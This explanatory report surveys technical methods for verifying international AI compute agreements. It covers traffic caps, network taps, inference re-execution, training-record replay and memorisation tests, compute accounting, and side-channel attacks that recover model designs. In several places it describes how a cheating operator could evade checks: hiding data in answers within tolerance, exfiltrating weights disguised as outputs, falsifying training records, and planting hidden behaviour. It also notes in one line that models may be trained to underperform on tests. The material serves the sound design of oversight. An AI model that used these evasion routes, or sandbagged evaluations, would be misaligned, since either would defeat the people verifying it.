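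Limiting traffic volume makes a data centre less flexible. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install basic monitoring software in a couple of person-weeks, but a cap that a rival state could trust requires physical changes. Operators would have to regroup their chips into pods and remove or slow the links between pods. Inspectors would have to check the machines for undeclared network equipment, including wireless devices, and then monitor them with cameras and spot checks. Lucid suggests that both sides design the network devices together and, if necessary, install one from each side in series.

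Lucid considers the restrictions on software the greatest burden. Many AI systems now search the web, run code or operate a browser, and Lucid's design would allow none of these inside a pod. The model would instead output a request for the tool, a program outside the pod would carry it out, and the result would come back as a new inference request. Because the router picks a pod at random, the new pod would have no record of the conversation and would have to reprocess all of it. Lucid expects modest re-engineering to be enough for most services but has not measured the loss of speed.

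The caps would hinder research more than customer service, because fine-tuning, interactive debugging and experiments with custom code would have to move out of the capped pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that a significant share of AI computing goes to experiments, but they did not test any experimental workloads. An AI company would therefore need a separate area for permitted research, where the verifier would have to rely on other methods.

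Volume also cannot show which of two models a pod is serving. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only broad quantities, such as the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert AI development.

Finally, operators could undo the changes quickly. Scher and Thiergart see this as partly an advantage, because governments may accept a restriction more readily if they can lift it when the rules change. But a government that left the agreement could also restore the fast links and start training on the same chips. The verifier would probably notice, since its cameras and inspectors would lose access, but the cap would no longer slow the training.

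## The case for recording traffic content

Traffic volume cannot show which models an operator runs or for what purpose, yet an agreement may set rules on both. In MIRI's system overview, Naci Cankaya suggests that states might agree to deploy only approved models, to ban uses such as covert influence campaigns, or to build only models whose written reasoning humans can follow. Cankaya expects that aggregate measures would reveal little about compliance with any of these rules.

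The overview therefore calls for evidence that identifies every forward pass on the operator's chips, so that the verifier can check any of them later. Cankaya bases this standard on the violation that seems hardest to detect, which is an operator secretly using an approved model for a banned purpose. A system that can detect this should also detect an unapproved model or a hidden training run.

Cankaya calls the requirement an assertion and asks readers whether it attempts too much. For a cap on training runs alone, it probably does, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe taps as similar to their bandwidth limits but more involved. But detailed records remain useful when the rules change, because the verifier can check the same kind of evidence against new terms. The verifier can also search old records again with better software, so an operator who cheats today has to guess what that software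 will look for.

### From a request to a verdict

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot. The question reaches a group of chips over a tapped link, and the answer returns the same way. Both are mixed with other users' traffic, file transfers and administrators' commands. The tap only divides this stream into groups of packets and hashes each group, without picking out or interpreting the question.

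The tap sends the hashes to the verifier over an optical fibre with a splitter, which gives the operator a copy of the same signal. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sends the verifier nothing else. The operator keeps the traffic itself and a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which request, answer or file. The manifest is only the operator's claim, but it lets the verifier choose what kind of record to check.

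Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the operator puts the stored traffic, the manifest entries and the settings of the original run into a sealed facility on the operator's site, where each side has its own computers. The computers hash the traffic again, reassemble the question and answer, run the declared model and compare its output with the recorded answer. Software then checks whether the agreement permits the model and the use. Both sides' computers must produce the same result before anything leaves the facility. If every check passes, the verifier learns only that the hashes it picked have passed.

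An operator fails the check outright if a record is missing or gives a different hash. The other failures are harder to interpret. If re-execution gives a different answer, the operator may have declared the wrong settings or the wrong work, or equipment may have malfunctioned. If the two sides' computers disagree, no verdict leaves the facility and an investigation begins. Cankaya warns that an operator could dismiss real violations as malfunctions, but that a verifier who treated every malfunction as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

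### What taps can see and what they cost

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) compares the places where a verifier could install taps. A tap captures only the traffic that reaches its level of the network, so its position determines what an operator could do unobserved.

| Position of the tap | What it can see | How much it records | Estimated share of data-centre cost |
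|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary with the outside world | Prompts, answers, administrators' commands, files | Everything | Below 0.01% |
| Storage links | Datasets read for training, weights loaded and saved | Hashes of everything | 0.3–0.75% |
| Links between groups of chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | Random samples | About 0.2% |
| Optical links within a group | Intermediate results of a model split across chips | Random samples | Up to 1.5% |

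The boundary is cheap to tap because little traffic crosses it. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s serving users produce 385,000 tokens a second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes once packaged for streaming, for a total of 96 megabytes a second. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 75 gigabytes a second. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the tapping equipment would cost about $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for Colossus 1, a data centre built by the AI company xAI.

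*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway at this boundary. A hash of the content cannot reveal information that the operator hides in the timing or addressing of packets, so the gateway also overwrites unused or arbitrary fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the opportunity to hide it. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number, both then reveal theirs, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can choose the result. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's components, so no processor has to be trusted by both sides. The splitters are pieces of fused glass, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

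Storing the traffic would cost much more than recording its hashes. For 100,000 chips working at full capacity, the paper estimates that the operator would need 1,260 petabytes of storage a year, or about €22.5 million in hard drives. That is less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and the estimate assumes wasteful packaging that the operator could mostly avoid.

The operator must also keep the hashes from revealing the content. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could compute the hashes of all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up the matches. Hashing 100 packets together makes such guessing impractical.

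Storage taps show which data the chips read and when the chips load or save a model. Cankaya gives two estimates of the taps' cost, 0.3–0.5% and 0.6–0.75% of the hardware's value. The listed parts add up to $35,000–60,000 for a 256-chip unit worth $12 million, which supports the lower estimate. If the existing optical parts are unsuitable for tapping, replacing them would add about $40,000.

Groups of chips exchange too much traffic to store in full. In Cankaya's example, a 256-chip unit has enough links to exchange 25.6 terabytes a second with other units, about 270,000 times its traffic with users. Storing a day of traffic at that rate would take more than 2 million terabytes. The tap could store the hashes instead, but the operator would still have to produce the original data when challenged.

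Cankaya therefore proposes to fit a splitter to every link between units and connect the links, one at a time and at random, to a shared recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per unit. The operator cannot tell which link the verifier is watching, so it may have to explain any transfer. Even a small sample is informative, because one set of gradients reflects a whole batch of training data, and the verifier can compare those gradients with a partial re-run of the declared training. The recorder may have to store the gradients themselves rather than hashes of them, since even a tiny error in the re-run would produce a different hash. That would put some of the operator's most sensitive data on a device that the verifier supplies.

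Even the splitters may cause optical links to fail, because they divert 5–10% of the light and many links have little to spare. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres suggesting that the loss would noticeably increase failures.

Copper links, which connect the 72 chips in NVIDIA's current racks, are harder to tap because a simple splitter does not work on them. A verifier would need modified switches or signal repeaters from the manufacturers, and Cankaya expects these to take at least a year to reach production. Larger copper-connected groups are coming, so simple splitters will miss more traffic. Google connects groups of more than 9,000 chips with a type of optical link that is especially difficult to tap. A whole frontier training run could fit inside one such group, where taps between groups would not record its traffic.

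### Comparing a re-run with the original

When a verifier reruns a model to check an operator's answers, the results will not always match, even if the operator is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests the chip is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, although the model always picked the most likely word.

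In this method, the verifier feeds the recorded question and answer through the model in one pass, rather than generating the answer again, and checks which token the model would have picked at each position. An early difference therefore does not invalidate the rest of the comparison. A single pass is also about three to five times faster than generating the answer token by token.

The method also has to deal with deliberate randomness. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that produces the same noise every time. If the operator records the seed, the verifier can use it too, and more than 98% of tokens then match exactly. For the rest, Karvonen and colleagues measure the gap

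δ = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓₒ + T gₒ).

Here v is the token that the verifier's run picks, and o is the one in the operator's record. For each token, ℓ is the model's score and g is the noise. T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If the tokens match, δ is zero. If they differ only because of rounding, δ is usually small because the two tokens were nearly tied. A large δ suggests that the operator ran something else.

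Karvonen and colleagues ran each model honestly on different chips and in different arrangements to decide how large a gap to tolerate. They averaged δ over many tokens and allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%. Then they deliberately changed the set-up and counted the tokens needed to detect each change reliably.

| Change from the declared set-up | Two models with 8 billion parameters | One model with 30 billion parameters, on mixed hardware |
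|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Stored intermediate results compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 tokens | Detected |
| Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | At most a few thousand tokens | Not reliably detected |

When the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest change in the larger model. Giving more weight to rare large gaps when combining them also helped. But one honest software package differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit compression did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison for that model. The two sides of an agreement would have to settle in advance which set-ups count as honest.

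These results are promising for enforcing a rule about which models an operator may run. A compressed copy behaves much like the original, so an entirely different model should be easier to detect. The false-alarm rate is a more serious weakness. At a rate of 1%, a verifier who makes 3,200 checks a day would get 32 false alarms, so each check would have to cover more tokens or use a stricter cut-off.

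If the operator also keeps a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit compression. But the fingerprint only shows that the declared model processed the text. The text could have come from somewhere else, so the verifier still needs to check how the tokens were picked.

Any tolerance also leaves an operator some room to hide information in its answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They wanted to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out of a company's servers, but the same check limits an operator who wants to get the results of forbidden work out of a data centre. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the amount of information that answers could hide to less than 0.5% of what they could otherwise carry. In their example,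 stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

A large data centre produces so much text that even this small share matters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calculates that 200,000 chips at full capacity could still leak 5 megabytes a second, enough to move a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer. Checking more records would not reveal the leak, because each would be within the tolerance.

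The remedy is to make re-runs exact. Cankaya argues in the system overview that a re-run can reproduce the original calculation bit for bit if the operator logs the details that affect rounding, of which the main one that changes from moment to moment is the number of requests handled together. According to the gateway paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results whatever that number is, apparently with little loss of speed. Exact re-runs, if they work across the industry, would remove the false alarms from rounding and most of the room for hidden information. Until then, that room for hidden information is the largest leak in the gateway design.

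### How many records to check

The number of checks a verifier needs does not depend on the size of the data centre. If 0.1% of records are false, the sampling formula gives 3,200 random checks a 96% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that every false record fails when checked.

This requires little re-execution. Suppose each hash covers 100 packets, each with one token from a different answer, and an answer has 500 tokens. To check 3,200 hashes, the verifier may have to re-run 320,000 answers, or 160 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second, that takes about 22 chip-hours, so one chip on each side could do this every day for a data centre of 100,000 chips.

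But a single transfer can matter to the verifier even if it makes up far less than 0.1% of traffic. Suppose an operator secretly trains a model with 70 billion parameters and sends out its 140 gigabytes of weights disguised as ordinary answers. In the gateway paper's example, 100,000 chips send about 40 gigabytes a second, or 3.5 million gigabytes a day, so the weights make up 0.004% of one day's traffic. With 3,200 checks a day, the verifier has a 12% chance of checking any part of them. Sending the weights more slowly would barely help the operator, as with random checks on chips.

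A 96% chance would take about 80,000 checks a day. Under the same assumptions, that would occupy about 23 chips on each side, still a tiny share of the data centre. A verifier enforcing a rule on training should therefore check tens of thousands of records a day, provided that the sealed facility can handle that many and false alarms are rare enough.

### What the taps can miss

Taps at the boundary are meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, but they do not directly detect the work. A state could secretly train a model, keep it inside the data centre and start using it on the day the state left the agreement. Storage taps might reveal the training run when the chips saved the model's weights, and sampling the links between chips might reveal the gradients they exchanged.

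Verifiers could use compute accounting to check whether the recorded requests leave the chips enough time for hidden training. Kimpson notes that re-execution would also tighten the limit that power readings place on hidden computation.

Cankaya expects most traffic at the boundary to be readable, because providers usually remove the user's encryption before the traffic reaches the data centre. The gateway paper assumes that traffic arrives encrypted, but places the device just behind the point where the operator decrypts it. If traffic is still encrypted at the tap, the operator can store the keys and supply them with the records.

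This does not work with confidential computing, because the hardware hides the keys even from the operator, who then cannot produce readable records. Cankaya reports that most frontier AI chips, including Google's, Amazon's and AMD's, still communicate without encryption, but that NVIDIA plans to encrypt much more. An agreement might have to forbid this kind of encryption on tapped links. Customers would then lose a protection against the operator, although taps that record everything leaving the site would make it easier to detect an operator who stole their data.

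Recording traffic depends on taps that intercept all or almost all communication with the chips, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The paper aims to limit any communication that avoids the taps to a few kilobits a second, because blocking it completely would cost far more. At 5 kilobits a second, moving a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, even with its weights compressed to one byte each.

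The proposed defences combine shielding, filters, sensors and unannounced inspections. MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost 0.1–0.5% as much as the hardware it protects, several times the cost of the boundary taps. Guards and inspectors would add to that cost, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. The estimate comes from three weeks of desk research, and MIRI expects that states would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting the design.

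Recording also reduces users' privacy, however little the verifier sees. The operator has to keep its users' prompts and answers for as long as the agreement requires. Providers that specialise in privacy now promise to log nothing and to erase data immediately, which they could no longer do. The archive would attract thieves, and courts or the operator's own government might demand access to it.

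### What engineers have built

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a bench test of one part of the system. The engineering firm sent traffic over a link at 400 gigabits a second and tried to hash every packet on a server with 32 processor cores. The fastest hashing methods kept up when packets were at least 1,500 bytes long, but not when they were much shorter. A more compact option, a specialised network processor from NVIDIA, managed only about 162 gigabits a second.

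The fastest hashing methods may not suit a treaty because they use a secret key. The operator would need the key to confirm that the tap reports only hashes, but these methods are not designed to stop someone who has the key from making false data match a recorded hash. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

A server on every link might be acceptable at the boundary, where a large data centre has relatively few links. Amodo Design thinks this is unlikely to be acceptable for schemes covering more than 10,000 links, which it expects to need custom hardware. Cankaya's cost estimates already assume reprogrammable chips of a kind that stock exchanges use to record trades. The German stock exchange has dozens of such devices, so fast and reliable recording is well established. Under a treaty, the operator must also be able to confirm that the device leaks nothing,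 which no one has demonstrated in hardware.

The gateway exists only as a design. Its developers have simulated part of it in software, at about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months with one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking. The demonstration would also have to settle how to define the traffic so that the operator can reproduce exactly the same bytes when the verifier asks for them, which Amodo Design calls the most important open question.

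## The case for inspecting training code and training records

Recorded traffic shows what went into and out of the chips, but many possible rules concern how a developer made a model. Supporters of the deepest level of access argue that a verifier needs the training code, the data and the saved weights to check compliance with those rules.

The basic reason to inspect training code and records, which Shavit gives in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, is that training a model for a beneficial purpose takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two runs may differ only in code and data. He compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges, which can make either reactor fuel or weapons material, depending on how long they run and how they are arranged. With training records, he argues, a verifier could check rules on data, such as a ban on material for cyberattacks, and rules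 on methods, such as one on the share of steps that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Testing the finished model can miss what happened in training. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier while secretly steering its answers on ten chosen images. All ten answers changed as intended, but overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

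### Fingerprints saved by the chips

Shavit's 2023 design links the weights found in a chip's memory to a record of how they got there. It works in four steps:

1. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip at random moments and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. A large model is spread over many chips, so this snapshot holds only part of it. The firmware keeps a hash of the snapshot on the chip or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
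2. The operator keeps a training record of every run, including full copies of the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints). The verifier receives only hashes of the record.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of the operator's chips, or have them brought to a neutral site. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the saved hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator names the training record that explains it. Computers that both sides trust then test whether the recorded training would have produced those weights, and whether it obeyed the rules.

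A snapshot of a model's weights identifies the training run that produced it, because the weights depend on everything that happened in training. Even if each weight is rounded to a single bit, a snapshot has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, so a record of some other run would not match it by chance. The operator has to keep records of small runs too, since a verifier cannot tell from part of a model how large the whole run was.

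The design depends on firmware that the operator cannot alter. Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. He also found no reliable way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt, and the design offers no guarantee about those.

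### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's version of the sampling formula allows for chips that hold no snapshot and spreads the inspections over the length of the run. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q(1 − e^(−rm)))] × m/T, with q = H/(aTC).

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 90% |
| H | Operations that the rule allows | 2.56 × 10^24 |
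| a | Operations one chip completes per day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| r | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| m | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |

Shavit gives an example in which the limit equals the size of the run that produced Google's PaLM model. Spread over a year, such a run needs about 81 chips, so q is 0.08%. A chip that has worked on it for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot. The verifier must inspect about 245 chips every 30 days, or 2,980 a year, which is 3% of the operator's chips. If the limit were about 10^25 operations, the European threshold, inspecting 771 chips a year would be enough.

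These figures assume that chips run at their theoretical peak. Real training runs at about 40% of that speed and needs more chips, so it is easier to catch. But a snapshot taken before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. The formula therefore gives a 90% chance of detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. To catch a run by the time it reaches the limit, the verifier would have to halve H and do about twice as many inspections.

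Shavit also estimated the staff needed for worldwide monitoring. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate covers only chip inspections, but every snapshot also needs a matching record, and someone has to test whether that record is true.

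### Testing a training record

A verifier could fully check a training record by repeating the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method that takes less, called proof of learning, for disputes over who trained a model. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps that follow it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It does this for a few segments and tolerates small differences, because repeating the same steps rarely gives exactly the same result.

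Checking compliance with an AI rule is harder than settling a dispute over who owns a model. Someone who falsely claims a model has to invent a training history at low cost, but an operator who broke a rule knows the true history and may spend more than the original run cost to fabricate a false one. Shavit left the design of a provably secure test as an open problem.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests cheap enough to apply to every segment. They used the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

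M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then fades. If the record puts d in the ninth segment, M should jump at the ninth checkpoint. Sampling 1% of the data is enough to see this. The verifier computes four sets of losses on samples of that size, and each calculation takes about a third of the work of training on the same example. The total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the cost of the run.

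Choi and colleagues also require the operator to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data then reshuffles all of it, which makes it very hard to find a different dataset that leads to the same final weights.

They tried the tests mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and falsified its record in several ways.

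| What was false in the record | Result |
|---|---|
| Invented checkpoints | Caught, because the model had not memorised the stated data |
| Two separate runs presented as one | Caught, because the weights jumped and memorisation of earlier data stopped at the join |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data never used | Flagged for replay |
| One segment with 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% more of a different kind | Missed by the memorisation test, but visible as an unusually large change in the weights |
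| A modest amount of extra data in a few segments | Missed |

The last row matters more for some rules than for others. An operator who secretly adds a little data barely changes the size of the run, so a cap on computation is still enforceable, but a ban on particular data is unenforceable because a small amount can be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where nobody can fix the data in advance.

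Su and colleagues later tried a simplified version of the memorisation test against an operator who knew about it. Attempts to manipulate a language model's answers succeeded 86% of the time, the same rate as with no test. The full method would also replay some segments, so this result is not a fair measure of that method, but it suggests that memorisation tests cannot replace replay.

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the data, weights and code and will keep them secret. A company might trust its own government's regulator with them, but a state is unlikely to trust a rival with them.

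### Replay at lower cost

Several projects in 2026 returned to replay and tried to reduce its overhead. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that takes a fingerprint of the model at every training step and replays a random 1% of steps. To make each fingerprint, the software multiplies the model's weights by fixed random matrices, which produces a much smaller set of numbers, and then hashes the result. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. In tests on a smaller model, the method detected added, omitted and replaced data almost every time once the changes were large enough to affect the model's behaviour. Detecting added data is the main advance on the 2023 tests.

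Replaying 1% of steps has a 95% chance of hitting a violation that spans 300 steps, but only a 10% chance of hitting one that spans ten. A larger weakness is that the recording software runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate the software's scrambled code. That assumption may be good enough for their purpose of making scientific results more trustworthy, but a treaty could not rely on it.

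Su and colleagues wanted replay to work when the verifier's chips differ from the operator's. They first replayed honest training on ten types of NVIDIA and AMD chip and measured how far the gradients differed. A later replay fails if its gradients differ by more than three times that amount. Comparing gradients worked much better than comparing weights, which is the method proof of learning uses. In 2,000-step replays on a language model, manipulation that stayed within the weight test's tolerance always succeeded, while manipulation that stayed within the gradient test's tolerance never did.

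With five checkers each replaying 5% of the run, the method added 14.3% to the computation. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage about 2,000-fold. But the overhead test trained only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters. A tolerance set on one dataset also does not always work on another. In one such case, the method wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest segments. At that rate, an audit of 25 segments has about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm.

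The method also relies on a financial deposit that a cheating operator would lose. If only one segment is false, a 5% sample misses it 95% of the time, so the deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating despite those odds. This could work for a cloud company with a paying customer, but it would hardly deter a government.

A verifier might get more from each replay by choosing steps that look suspicious. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning runs of 200 steps. If one step in such a run is false, ten steps chosen at random have a 5% chance of including it. If ten are false, the chance of including at least one is 41%. Xia and colleagues instead drew more of the sample from steps where the reported loss or the size of the weight change was unusual. For the same chance of catching a false step, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the trainer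 had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. When the trainer had skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer because the skipped steps did not stand out, so a verifier who doesn't know what kind of violation to expect is safer with a random sample. Xia and colleagues also knew which steps were false when they set the number of checks.

Exact replay would remove the need for any tolerance. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any step and get identical bits, whether on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. Their software fixes the order of every sum and keeps the data in the same order regardless of the number of machines, which makes it somewhat slower. The run shows that exact replay across different hardware is possible, but not how to do it confidentially, because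 Donaghy and colleagues published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

Some checks take more compute than retraining. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the verifier starts with a full reference run, and the whole check takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as repeating the training once.

None of this work was done near frontier scale. If the 19% slowdown held for the run of 10^26 operations on 32,000 chips, the operator would need about 6,000 more chips to finish on time. Shavit expects operators to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and very strict verification has sometimes deterred states from joining arms control agreements.

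### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

A true record of one training run does not rule out a second, undeclared run, so the verifier also needs compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a full version, in which the declared work fills all of the data centres' capacity. Scher and Thiergart ask the operator to show only that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

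The companies and states with the most chips are the most able to break the rule, and they also have to account for the largest share of their chip-hours. An operator with 100,000 chips can rule out the 90-day run of 10^26 operations on 32,000 chips by accounting for a little over 68% of its chip-hours, but one with a million chips has to account for almost 97%. To rule out a run of 10^25 operations, the larger operator would have to account for 99.7%, including failed jobs, small experiments and idle time.

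Measuring how much work a chip has done is also hard, as the limits of power readings show. Comparing declared operations with the chips' peak capacity does not work, because even an honest operator's training leaves about 60% of that peak unused. One option Baker and colleagues list is to count chip-hours instead, assuming that the operator ran its declared work efficiently. The verifier then has to repeat samples of the work to check that it needs the hours declared, since an operator that overstated them would have time for something else.

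Shavit's snapshots avoid much of this problem. If a chip saves its weights at random moments, a hidden run leaves snapshots that match no declared record, and the verifier does not have to add up the compute used. Compute accounting requires less from the chip but much more complete records. For chips without trustworthy snapshot firmware, including most of those already in use, a verifier has to rely on accounting.

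### What the records can establish

The table lists what Shavit, Choi and colleagues, and Petrie and colleagues expect a verified record to show, along with the main limit in each case.

| Question | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation went into the model? | Every step, traced back to random starting weights | Earlier computation can enter through the inputs, for instance in data that another model produced |
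| Did training begin from another model? | Starting weights that match an agreed random generator | Fine-tuned models also need the original model's record |
| Which data did the developer use? | The data itself, or hashes of it, in order | Small undeclared additions can escape |
| Which methods? | Code and settings | The rule must be precise enough to check |
| What can the model do? | Tests on the saved weights | A developer may train a model to do badly on tests |
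| What is the model for? | Training data and written goals | Intent is not a technical property |

This level of access has its clearest advantage in the first four rows. Traffic records can help with some of them, but a verifier with only those records must infer the method from its inputs and outputs. Even complete records offer only clues about purpose. Petrie and colleagues think a verifier could confirm that a developer trained a model to follow a particular written set of principles, though how to do so in practice is an open problem. Confirming this would not establish whether the model follows those principles.

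### What inspectors would learn

A training record combines the weights, data and methods that an operator most wants to protect, so it is more valuable to thieves than the final weights alone. Shavit notes that the operator has to store it until the verifier finishes, and that each checkpoint may take up terabytes.

His answer resembles the sealed facility for checking recorded traffic. The operator loads the record onto a cluster that both sides trust, and the verifier learns only whether the record passed. Scher and Thiergart say such shared infrastructure would be hard to achieve. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware might one day do the same job.

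Agreeing on the tests is part of the difficulty. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, but a rival state would object to a secret test as it would to a secret classifier.

Software can also apply only precisely stated rules. If a rule requires judgement, for instance about whether a training method is safe, a person may have to read the code. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the verifier's representative could do this in a controlled room, watched by the operator, and leave with only what they remember. This protects weights and datasets well, since nobody can memorise 140 gigabytes, but it does not protect algorithmic methods. An improvement that took a laboratory months to find may be a few lines long, and even an honest inspector who has understood it might later use it without meaning to.

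The risk of a leak depends on who the inspector works for. A national regulator can bind its staff to secrecy and prosecute leaks, and the US Census Bureau lets approved researchers use confidential data in secured centres. An inspector from a rival state answers to a government that would gain from a leak. Petrie and colleagues propose that an AI agent might eventually replace the human inspector and report only its conclusion, but both sides would then have to trust the agent.

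## What content-free readings reveal about models and users

Supporters of shallower access argue that chip counters, power readings and traffic shape avoid the risk of leaks because they contain no weights, code or prompts. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call their nine counters content-agnostic. They think this answers the legal and ethical objections to letting a regulator inspect proprietary work in a shared cloud. They also think governments are more likely to adopt monitoring that protects compliant companies.

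Part of this argument is sound. One reading a second was enough to recognise training, but too slow to show individual layers of a model, which a chip usually finishes in far less than a second. But Rahman and Tajdari infer privacy from the kind of signal they use, without testing what an attacker could recover. Security researchers have run such tests on faster sensors and on network traffic, and have recovered a good deal of information.

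### The design of a model

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, recovered a network's layers by watching a chip's connections to its memory and to the host computer. The memory connection showed the address and time of each access and whether it was a read or a write. The host connection showed when each operation started and finished, and how much data the chip and the host copied between them. The attack did not read the data itself, so encrypting the data would not have stopped it. From these events they worked out how long each operation took and how much data it moved, but using these features alone they misidentified about 30% of operations. They corrected many of the errors with a method from speech recognition that uses neighbouring operations to help identify each one. The attack required probes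 on the hardware's internal connections, which is more access than a power or traffic meter needs.

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a chip's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. Each kind of operation draws current in its own pattern, and the current drops briefly between operations while the chip's cores wait for one another. Software trained on labelled recordings recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. It also estimated the settings of one common type of layer with 96–97% accuracy. Most of these networks were image classifiers, tiny by current standards.

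This result matters for verification because Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around the same kind of cable and took about 200 times as many readings a second. They did not measure what their probe reveals. Their language models are much larger than Maia and colleagues' networks and built differently, so the attack might not carry over directly. Still, an operator would be right to assume the probe reveals something about a model's design until someone shows otherwise.

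Since then, the distance has grown from millimetres to metres. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an antenna to pick up radio waves whose strength varies with a chip's memory activity. At 8 million readings a second, they identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and layer settings with 94.0% accuracy on five consumer chips. The attack worked through a concrete wall and from up to six metres away, but at seven metres the accuracy for layers fell to 42.3%. It also worked on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Xiao and colleagues left models spread over many chips to future work, because an attacker would have to separate the chips' signals. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing an antenna beside a rack to read its clock speed, and that antenna would be well within the six-metre range.

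Weights are much harder to recover. Maia and colleagues found that their signal depended on the kind of operation, not on the numbers being processed. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights, but from a two-layer image network, with a probe directly above the bare chip and 20 billion readings a second. Their method tries every possible value of a weight, predicts how much energy the chip would use for each, and keeps the value that best fits the recordings.

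They then tested a language model with a billion parameters, using an antenna one metre away behind glass. Even with 2 million recordings, they could only narrow down the possible values of single weights, and only by assuming they already knew seven others used in the same calculation. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the signal from a distance is not yet practical. But the signal clearly showed how many tokens the model wrote, and that larger batches of requests took longer. Sensors like those proposed for verification therefore put a model's design at far more risk than its weights.

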